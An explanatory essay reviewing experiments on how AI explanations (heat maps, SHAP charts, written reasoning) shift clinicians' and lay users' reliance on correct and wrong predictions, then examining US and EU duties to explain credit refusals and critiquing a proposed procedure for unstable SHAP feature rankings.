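These heat maps pointed to the model's actual bias, unlike the ones that hardly changed when the model's weights were scrambled. Pneumonia is a lung infection, but in an example from the University of Michigan, the biased model's map highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient, who didn't have it.

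Sarah Jabbour says the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A heat map shows where the model found something but not what it found. A clinician who sees the spine highlighted on the heat map has to work out that the spine reveals age, that the model is using age as a stand-in for pneumonia, and that its prediction is therefore worthless. She could just as easily decide that the map is slightly imprecise. Even if she rejects the prediction, she is left with only her own judgment, which the number she has just seen may still influence.

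We can't tell from the study which of these steps failed. Researchers could find out by asking clinicians, before they make a diagnosis, what the model relied on. If the clinicians answered "the bones" and still followed the prediction, a clearer heat map wouldn't help much.

A list of features might have worked better, because "age: +40 points" is much easier to understand than a coloured spine. *Preference for Explainable AI* offers some evidence for this from lending. Its participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with help from an AI that predicted defaults. They were more likely to override the AI's recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised borrowers who were female or not white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

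I would not expect doctors who saw age at the top of a list to override the model as the loan officers did. A penalty for being female is obviously objectionable in a loan decision, but old age does raise the risk of pneumonia. The loan officers also overrode the recommendations that would have made the lender the most money, so they weren't correcting an error.

Stability tests that reveal swapping features would not have caught this fault either, because a model trained to predict age would probably highlight bones after every retraining and on every rerun. The clinicians' accuracy could still fall by about nine points even if the explanation were stable and faithful and showed what was wrong.

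### Doctors who could check the AI against results

If explanations don't expose a bad model, doctors might still notice that its predictions don't come true. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. For each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, the physicians decided whether to give a drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity.

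The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label | Correct rating |
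|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

It was defensible for the physicians to give the label some weight when they rated the working drug. A typical physician gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, the two recovery rates would often differ by 14 points or more by chance.

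That excuse doesn't apply to the useless drug. A typical physician left about 19 of the low-sensitivity patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, the same proportion as recovered with treatment, yet the average rating for that group was 47.

Vinas and colleagues showed the physicians no explanations, so their study didn't test whether explanations help. Their results suggest that experience with a bad model won't reliably teach physicians to correct for its errors, at least over 60 patients. The setting was artificial, since the physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label and weren't told whether the AI had been validated. In practice, doctors would have other information to weigh against the AI's output.

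### Written explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Some newer systems explain a prediction in sentences. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared such text with heat maps and other displays. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. The AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows how its advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

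| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations simply made people follow the AI more often. Written explanations still did better overall because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would do worse than the plain prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. A biased model could easily fall below that for the patients its bias affects, even if its overall accuracy were excellent.

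The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly reduced their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A fall as large as the one in the respiratory study would have eliminated nearly all their correct answers. Counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be more informative. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence for the value of experience, because the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

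In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 257 medical students in China. The students chose among five medications in each of 15 cases, with advice from GPT-4o, a language model that was right about 73% of the time. Adding the model's written reasoning raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong, for an average gain of 3.3 points. Another draft by Khanna and colleagues reports the two effects as 4.3 and 4.6 points, so the size of the effects is less certain than their direction.

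Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves, who lost 12.4 points. A bad argument doesn't hurt someone who already knows the answer and can ignore it, or someone who would have been wrong anyway.

These written explanations differ from SHAP scores. A language model writes an argument for a diagnosis, and nothing guarantees that the argument matches the calculation behind the diagnosis. A SHAP chart is less fluent and may be less persuasive, so we shouldn't assume it would have effects of the same size.

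### Explanations that improved decisions

An explanation can also help people catch mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that this was possible in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, although most studies at the time had found no such benefit. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide a clear recent example in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with six correct and four incorrect AI answers.

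| Information shown | Overall accuracy | Wrong AI answers that students corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's own explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanation did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. They also followed its correct answers more often, so the explanation didn't just make them more suspicious or more trusting.

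The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people pick the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. In another experiment, with 100 students, none of the added displays significantly improved on the AI's answer alone.

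In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues made a stronger claim about the puzzles. They described a "Persuasion Paradox" and reported that written explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from AI errors, while showing probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy. In the revised version, students corrected 16.2% of wrong answers with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities, but the differences between the displays fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). With 20 students per display, the study was too small to establish whether the displays differ in effect, so the revision is right to be more cautious.

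A likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check a logical argument against the question and see if a step doesn't follow. They can't check "lactate: +12 points" this way, because the calculation is inside the model. Cohen and colleagues suggest a related reason, that words suit verbal problems better than spatial ones. They also point out that the two tasks used different AI models, so their experiments can't isolate the cause.

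In a loan experiment by Cau (2025), counterfactual explanations raised accuracy and feature explanations did not, although participants found the counterfactual ones harder to understand. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different prediction, such as a smaller loan. It shows part of how the model behaves, which readers can compare with their own sense of what should matter.

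Another approach is to vary the explanation with the user's trust in the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people a supporting explanation when their trust was low and a counter-explanation when it was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% in experiments with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. A hospital using this method would need a way to track each doctor's trust.

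The simplest proposal is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) presents this as a lesson from the skin study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the preprint, seeing the AI's diagnosis first made physicians more likely to defer to it, especially with written explanations, but their final accuracy was about the same either way.

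### Telling people how sure the AI is

A developer could also state how reliable each prediction is. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that people working with an AI did better on every task than people or the AI alone, but explanations seemed to add nothing once people could see the AI's confidence. In Cau's loan experiment, high stated confidence made people rely on the AI more, which is desirable if the AI is usually right when confident and dangerous otherwise. In the LSAT experiment, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why showing the probabilities didn't help.

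Khanna and colleagues tested explanations and probabilities together. Half the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. The researchers think the explanation persuaded students who were unsure to choose the wrong answer.

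Both figures measure the effect of adding an explanation, so they don't show that stating uncertainty is itself harmful. The format also divided the full 100% between two of the five drugs, which implied that the other three couldn't be right. Leaving some probability for "none of these" might have made the students more careful.

All these probabilities concern the prediction. Participants in these experiments weren't told that the order of the features was uncertain, whether through error bars on the scores, ties, or a note that two features often swap places, so we don't know how a doctor would respond to that information. She might sensibly stop caring which of two blood pressure measurements ranks higher. But she might take the error bars as a sign that the predicted risk is unreliable and ignore a good prediction, or trust the whole display more because it seems honest.

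An experiment could distinguish these reactions by showing doctors the same patients and predictions, some of them wrong, with different versions of the SHAP chart: the usual ranking, one with error bars, and one showing ties. The doctors would make one decision that depends on the ranking, such as which measurement to repeat first, and one that depends on the prediction, such as whether to start treatment. If the new charts changed only the first decision, they would be working as intended. Developers should run a test like this before they finalize the wording of any disclosure.

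### What people say about explanations

People's opinions of an explanation poorly predict how it affects their decisions. In the puzzle experiment with three answers, the students' confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after they saw an explanation, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Among the physicians who treated imaginary patients, those who called the AI reliable were no more likely than the others to be swayed by its labels when they decided whom to treat.

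*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) showed clinicians an AI's result alone, with a SHAP chart, and with an explanation in clinical language. They accepted the AI's advice most when they had the clinical explanation, and acceptance correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability ratings. But greater acceptance is only good if the advice is right, and the experiments with written explanations suggest that clinicians would also accept wrong advice more often.

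The form of an explanation can matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. When the researchers accounted for format, this advantage seemed to come mostly from a preference for text over charts.

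In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff praised the colours and bars of SHAP charts, and many said the explanations matched their clinical experience. One clinician liked seeing NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top because they would have guessed the same. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Agreement with clinical experience makes an explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to the model.

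### What vignettes can show about practice

Vignettes are well suited to showing that a display changes decisions, because every clinician sees the same patients and the researchers know the right answers and assign the displays at random. Researchers can also include dangerous advice without hurting anyone. No ethics committee would let Jabbour and colleagues use a model that diagnoses pneumonia because a patient is old on real patients.

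An effect measured in a vignette study may be larger or smaller in a hospital. Half of the AI-assisted patients in the respiratory study came with biased predictions, which is probably far more than a doctor would see on a ward. There, she could also examine the patient again, order another scan or ask a colleague, and any of these might correct the mistake. But she would be busier and more tired than someone filling in a survey, and might look at the heat map only briefly or not at all.

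Some researchers have tested physicians in more realistic conditions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 intensive-care physicians as they responded to safe and unsafe AI recommendations with explanations. Eye tracking can show whether doctors look at an explanation before they act. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians questioned a simulated patient by voice while an AI assisted them. This is closer to a real consultation than reading a page of text, but the study measured the physicians' performance, not health outcomes.

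A short experiment also can't detect changes that take months. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research in which endoscopists became worse at finding abnormalities unaided after using AI routinely. Doctors might become similarly careless about explanations after seeing a few hundred unremarkable ones, or they might learn to spot the strange ones. Training may not prevent the carelessness, since the same paper cites a study in which lessons about AI failed to eliminate overreliance.

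To find out what happens in practice, a hospital could randomly assign wards to receive predictions with or without explanations, and record whether doctors followed or overrode each prediction. Once the final diagnoses were known, researchers could compare how often doctors in each group had overridden the model when it was wrong. Such a trial would need many patients, because a good model is seldom wrong, but it would measure the benefit that regulators hope explanations provide.

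## Credit refusals and the legal duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a US lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant reasons, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must state the principal reasons or explain how the applicant can get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

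The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers these rules. Under its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must give a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it would puzzle her. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so the letter can say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

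### From SHAP scores to a refusal letter

A lender that uses SHAP can compute the applicant's scores, drop the features that lowered her predicted risk, and match the highest-scoring features that remain to phrases from a standard list. Suppose her scores are +6 points for salary, +5 for bonus, +4 for late payments, +2 for a short credit history and −3 for savings. The lender drops savings because it lowered her predicted risk. If the list has separate phrases for salary and bonus, the lender gives four reasons in the letter. If both match "insufficient income", the lender can combine them into one reason with a score of 11 points and give three reasons. The reasons have to be specific, which limits how far the lender can merge features.

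Some refusals have causes other than the model's score. If the lender automatically rejects anyone who has been bankrupt, the refusal letter must name the bankruptcy, whatever SHAP shows. If the applicant passes the model but an employee then turns her down, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. The CFPB describes two that it accepts, both written for scorecards, which add up points for each factor. One picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. The other compares her with all applicants. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 155 points:

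| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 15 | 100 | 40 |
| Savings | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 25 |

The main reason is savings under the first method and payment history under the second. With independent filling-in, a factor's SHAP score on such a model is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average points for it in the background data, so both shortfalls are exact SHAP scores with the sign reversed. The two methods differ only in who is in the background data. US rules therefore already allow two different main reasons for the same applicant and the same model.

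Boosted trees and neural networks don't assign separate points to each factor, so neither method applies to them directly. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar", but these models have no scorecard results to compare with. A lender that uses SHAP to explain a complex model is therefore relying on a reasonable analogy with scorecards.

### The regulator's position on complex models

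The CFPB was at first relaxed about this. In *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, a page it has since archived, the agency wrote that the flexibility of the existing rules can be compatible with AI.

The CFPB later took a firmer line in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), telling lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A lender can't use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. In a footnote, the CFPB called explanations computed after the fact (a category that includes SHAP) approximations. It said lenders must be able to validate their accuracy and warned that this may not be possible for less interpretable models.

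That document was a circular, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists it among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on sample forms for refusal letters. The withdrawal removed the explicit warning about validating explanations, but its legal effect is small. Circulars are statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on lenders, according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which remain in place.

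The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report by Congress's audit office, lists rules on discrimination and on discouraging people from applying among the subjects of the amendment, but not refusal letters.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the agency issued "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026 and that it repeats the 2022 position. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools, and his column is the only known source for this circular. Its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that he may have confused the two. Lenders' basic duty is the same whether or not the newer circular exists.

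States can add their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they used AI, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes. This list doesn't depend on SHAP's rankings, so retraining the model or rerunning SHAP can't make it wrong, but it doesn't show which items affected the decision.

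### 6,602 simulated refusals

Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender to see how often retraining would change the stated reason. They generated 10,000 loan applications with eight features. Five were kinds of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) with a correlation of 0.7, and the other three were uncorrelated. They trained 25 XGBoost models on these data and examined 6,602 refused applications.

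For 43.2% of the refused applicants, or about 2,850 people, the top reason depended on which model the researchers used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, affecting 10.8%. The top two reasons varied between models for 71.8%. The cause is the same as for the tumour measurements.

The 43.2% seems to count every refused applicant for whom even one of the 25 models gave a different top reason, so it depends on the number of models compared. If only one model differed for each of these applicants, two models picked at random would give different top reasons for only 3.5% of all refused applicants. If the 25 models were split almost evenly between two reasons for each of these applicants, that rate would be about 22%. The rate for two randomly picked models would be more useful to a lender that replaces one model with another.

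The 43.2% figure also isn't the share of letters that would change. A letter can list about four reasons, and the rules don't require it to rank them, so an applicant whose top two reasons switched order could get a letter with the same content. And if the lender describes all five kinds of income as "insufficient income", a switch among them wouldn't change the letter. Some of the changes may have been between income and one of the other three features, which would matter more. To find out how many applicants would be told something different, the researchers would have to use a lender's list of phrases to turn the scores into letters, then compare the letters.

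In a second simulation, Caraker and colleagues imitated the correlations in US credit data, with one hidden "creditworthiness" factor behind most of the features. This setup also favored swaps in the global ranking, but only 2 of 25 models (8%) reversed the order of income and the ratio of debt to income, which had a correlation of 0.99. No model reversed income and credit score, which had a correlation of 0.98. The paper's introduction uses income and the debt ratio as its main example and suggests that each could rank higher about half the time at correlations of only 0.7 to 0.85, which the simulation doesn't support.

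### Whether a faithful notice can be false

Suppose a lender computes exact feature scores for the model it used and, based on them, writes to an applicant that the refusal was due to salary. If the lender had used another model, trained the same way and just as accurate, the reason would have been bonus. Caraker and colleagues compare such a reason to a coin flip, which suggests that something is wrong with the letter.

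The letter is accurate under the wording of the rule, which requires the reasons to describe the factors that this lender actually scored. The other model had no part in the decision. For human decisions, the CFPB likewise requires the reasons to relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed. If one loan officer refuses an application because of the applicant's debts, her letter is accurate even if a colleague would have refused it over the applicant's job history.

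The wording is more of a problem for the remedy that Caraker and colleagues recommend, which is to average the explanations of many models. If a single model made the decision, an averaged list could name a factor that model barely used or omit one of the principal reasons for the refusal. They call the averaged ranking a defensible explanation for refusal letters, but it is easier to defend if the lender also bases its decisions on the average of those models.

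The case against the letter rests on the purpose of these notices. According to the CFPB's 2022 circular, they are mainly meant to discourage discrimination and to educate applicants so that they can improve their credit or have mistakes corrected. An applicant who wants to know what to change cares about the model that will score her next application, which may be a retrained version.

For example, suppose a lender accepts risks of up to 30%, and its model gives an applicant 38%. In this model, an extra $10,000 of salary lowers the risk by 8 points and an extra $10,000 of bonus lowers it by 2. The refusal letter gives her salary as the reason, so she finds a job with a salary $10,000 higher. Meanwhile, the lender has retrained the model, and the two effects have swapped. Her risk falls only to 36%, and the lender refuses her again. Both models might rate most people almost identically, because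 salary and bonus usually rise together, but she raised only her salary. An extra $8,000 of each would have brought her risk down to 30% under either model.

This harms the applicant, but the rules allow a letter to be accurate yet unhelpful. The lender need only give a reason such as "length of residence", not advice on how to get approved. Even if the lender never retrained the model, SHAP scores wouldn't reliably show her which change would help, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved. The lender could help her more by entering a higher salary or a smaller loan into the model and telling her the result, with a warning that the model may change.

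Discrimination is a stronger reason to worry about letters that are only faithful to the model. A lender could train 25 equally accurate models and choose the one whose reasons look most innocent. Every letter would describe that model correctly, but applicants couldn't tell that the lender had chosen it for how its reasons looked. Caraker and colleagues raise a related problem for auditors who use SHAP to look for *proxies*, features that stand in for something like race. If a suspicious feature is correlated with a harmless one of similar importance, a different training seed can change which one the auditor flags. Auditors could avoid this problem by directly comparing the model's decisions for different groups.

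A letter would more clearly break the rule if its reasons came from sampling error. If a lender had used the one SHAP run that ranked applicant 187's existing loans second, its letter would probably have named a factor that was not a principal reason for the model's decision, and showing this would not require comparing the model with another. A lender worried about its legal position should therefore first reduce the variation between reruns, by computing exact scores or drawing many more samples, and should record which background data it used.

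### What European law requires

European law divides the duty to explain among several rules, some of which also cover hospitals. The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), apply to *high-risk* systems. These include the systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Most clinical AI is high-risk for a different reason, which is that it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before it goes on sale.

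Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them, such as banks or hospitals, to interpret their output. Developers must also supply instructions that describe the systems' accuracy, limitations and certain known risks. The article gives no rights to refused applicants or patients.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone who is seriously affected by a decision based on the output of an Annex III system can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this applies even if a human made the final decision. Article 86 doesn't mention feature scores or rankings, or specify how many reasons to give.

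Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

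The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

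The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a list of SHAP scores doesn't provide. The US applicant with the new job needed the same kind of explanation. A lender can produce one by running the model on changed data, and the answer will be correct for that model even if its feature ranking is unstable.

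The rules apply to credit and medicine as follows:

| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | Credit scoring | Clinical software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Developer | The bank or hospital | Yes | Yes, if it is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank or hospital | The person affected | Yes | Only Annex III uses, such as emergency triage |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever controls the data | The person affected | If the decision is automated | Rarely, because a clinician usually decides |

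So if sepsis software is high-risk only as a medical device, a patient whose doctor consults its score can't normally use Article 86 to demand an explanation. The line between automated and human decisions is less firm than the last row suggests. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

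The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For Annex III systems, including credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives the date for medical devices as 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which was also due to start on 2 August 2026 but is in a different chapter from the duties on developers. A European applicant who wants an explanation today has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

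### Unstable rankings as a "known and foreseeable circumstance"

Caraker and colleagues argue that the AI Act requires developers to disclose unstable feature rankings. They describe the instability as a "known and foreseeable circumstance" under Article 13(3)(b)(ii), which they quote as covering circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The quotation is wrong. Point (ii), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, covers circumstances that may affect the system's expected "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". The words about health, safety and fundamental rights are in point (iii).

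The difference matters because unstable rankings fit point (ii) badly. The rankings differ among models that predict about equally well, so the instability doesn't make the system less accurate. Robustness is a slightly better argument. The Act calls for high-risk systems to withstand errors and inconsistencies, and the feature list could be treated as an output that should be consistent. But a locked model with exact scores gives the same list every time, so the argument works only if the developer retrains the system while customers are using it, or if the list changes on a rerun.

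Point (iii) is more promising. It covers known or foreseeable circumstances of the system's use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also refers to circumstances "related to the use" of the system. If a bank copies the top reason into its refusal letters and that reason is wrong, an applicant could fail to notice that she has grounds to complain of discrimination. This risk comes from how the bank uses the ranking, so a developer would have to consider how its customers use it. If nobody relies on the order of the features, it is hard to see what risk the developer would have to disclose.

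Caraker and colleagues go much further. They write that any provider whose model has correlated features, however weak the correlation, is potentially breaking the law if it doesn't disclose the instability. Nearly every data set has some correlated features, yet they found no unstable pairs in their own tests of the Lending Club data. They call the instability a mathematical certainty, but their theorem applies only if retraining can reverse a pair. The developer has to measure how often that happens in a particular system.

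Caraker and colleagues also interpret the Act as requiring developers to test systematically for unstable feature rankings, and requiring banks and hospitals that have received a warning to ask for explanations averaged over several models. The Act contains neither duty and doesn't mention feature rankings, retraining tests or averaged explanations. They label the whole mapping as their own interpretation, which no authority has reviewed, but the paper's summary for regulators omits this.

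Other parts of Article 13 give them a better argument. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, and must help users interpret that output properly. A developer that sells a credit model with a SHAP chart arguably has to tell the bank which background data the chart uses and how much the chart's scores vary when it is rerun. If the developer plans to retrain the model every year, it should also mention that salary and bonus often swap ranks in the chart after retraining, so that the bank could write "income" in its letters instead.

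## A proposal to retrain, average and report ties

Writing "income" in place of salary and bonus is one case of a general procedure that Caraker and colleagues recommend for models with correlated features. Since no fixed ranking can agree with models that disagree with each other, they stop trying to rank every pair. An analyst who follows the procedure takes these steps:

1. Compute the correlation between every two features, and group those with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction.
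2. Train one model and screen it for pairs within a group that it uses about equally often.
3. If the screen flags any pairs, train five models with different seeds and calculate a statistic called *Z* for each flagged pair.
4. If *Z* is below 1.96, train at least 25 models and average their SHAP scores.
5. Report features as tied if their order is still in doubt.

If the screen flags nothing, the analyst stops after step 2 and treats the single model's SHAP ranking as reliable.

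*Z* is the average difference in importance between two features, divided by its standard error:

$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

Here *D* is the difference between the two features' scores in one model, *D̄* is its average over *M* models, and *s* is its standard deviation across those models.

The whole workflow runs quickly on tables of data, taking under two and a half minutes in a test with 500 features and 20 models. Retraining a large image network 25 times would take far more computing time.

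Step 1 misses some pairs, because two features can swap ranks without being correlated. This can happen whenever the average difference in their importance is small compared with the variation between models. An analyst who has already trained several models should check every pair near the top of the list.

### Job and telephone in German Credit

Caraker and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a version of German Credit with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They lowered the correlation threshold to 0.3, which gave four groups of features. The screen flagged one pair, type of job and whether the applicant had a telephone. With five models, the pair had a *Z* of 0.64 and a flip rate of 40%, presumably because two of the five put the pair in the less common order. When they averaged over 25 models, the flip rate fell to zero. The highest average scores were 0.87 for the checking account,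 0.44 for the loan's duration, 0.43 for its amount and 0.35 for its purpose.

Job and telephone are not among those four features, so a refusal letter would rarely mention either. The order of duration and amount matters more, and their averages differ by only 0.01. Larger loans usually run longer, so the two are probably correlated, but the paper lists duration first and gives no *Z* for the pair.

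A second example, on credit card customers in Taiwan, suits the procedure better. The features include the customer's bill in each of six consecutive months, and correlations reach 0.95. With explanations averaged over 25 models, the mean flip rate for correlated pairs was 4%, but the rate for the bills of months 5 and 6 was still 16%. A lender can report "recent bills" as one item and lose almost no useful information.

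### What one model can reveal

The screen in step 2 counts how many of a model's trees use each feature. If *p* is the share of trees that use a feature, the screen's version of *Z* for features *j* and *k* is

$$Z_{\text{screen}} = \frac{|p_j - p_k|}{\sqrt{\bigl(p_j(1-p_j)+p_k(1-p_k)\bigr)/T}}$$

*T* is the number of trees, reduced because each tree depends on earlier ones. With typical settings, 100 trees count as about 74. If 30% of the trees use one feature and 25% use the other, the result is 0.68, and the screen flags the pair.

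On the breast cancer data, the screen flagged 49 pairs, of which 46 were unstable, with flip rates above 10% across 50 models. The screen's *precision* was therefore 94%, but its *recall*, the share of all unstable pairs that it found, was only 27%, so it missed about 120.

Precision was lower on several other data sets:

| Data set | Features | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 100% |
| Heart disease | 13 | 100% |
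| Breast cancer | 30 | 94% |
| German Credit | 20 | 67% |
| Communities and crime | 126 | 67% |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 58% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 50% |
| House prices in Ames, Iowa | 76 | 48% |

Caraker and colleagues blame the low values on data sets with many features, where each feature appears in few trees. That can't be the whole explanation, since the diabetes data have only ten features.

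The low recall is the bigger problem. It occurs because an early split can lead one model to rely heavily on perimeter and another to rely heavily on area, so one feature looks clearly more important within each model. The screen finds pairs of features that a model uses equally, but it can't find pairs where the more important feature changes from model to model.

The procedure should therefore continue even when the screen flags nothing. A flag is a useful warning on some data sets, but an analyst has to retrain the model to see what retraining does.

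### What a *Z* above 1.96 establishes

The paper states that when *Z* is at least 1.96, the flip rate is at most about 2.5% and the ranking of the pair is stable. Its own formula contradicts this. If the differences between the two scores follow a normal distribution, the share of single models that reverse the usual order is

$$\text{flip rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{Z}{\sqrt{M}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. *Z*/√*M* is the average gap between the two scores divided by the gap's standard deviation, which I'll call the *gap ratio*. For a fixed *Z*, the gap ratio gets smaller as the number of models grows:

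| Models trained | Gap ratio when *Z* = 1.96 | Flip rate when *Z* = 1.96 | *Z* needed for a 5% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 19% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 27% | 5.2 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 35% | 8.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 39% | 11.6 |

A pair of features can pass the test with 25 models even though about a third of those models rank the two in the opposite order. The paper's figure of 2.5% would be right if the gap ratio were 1.96, so the paper seems to have confused the standard error with the standard deviation.

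The breast cancer results show the same problem. The 1.96 rule, apparently applied to all 50 models, flagged 47 pairs, all unstable, but it did not flag about 120 others with flip rates above 10%.

The formula overestimates the flip rate when gap ratios are small. Caraker and colleagues checked it on 1,325 correlated pairs from six data sets. For gap ratios between 0.5 and 1, it predicted an average flip rate of 22.7%, and the measured rate was 22.9%. Below 0.5, it predicted 40%, but the measured rate was 18%. One likely reason is that many of these pairs involve features the models hardly use, so both scores are often zero and the features tie. The 19% for five models is therefore more trustworthy than the 35% for 25 models, though even 18% is far above 2.5%.

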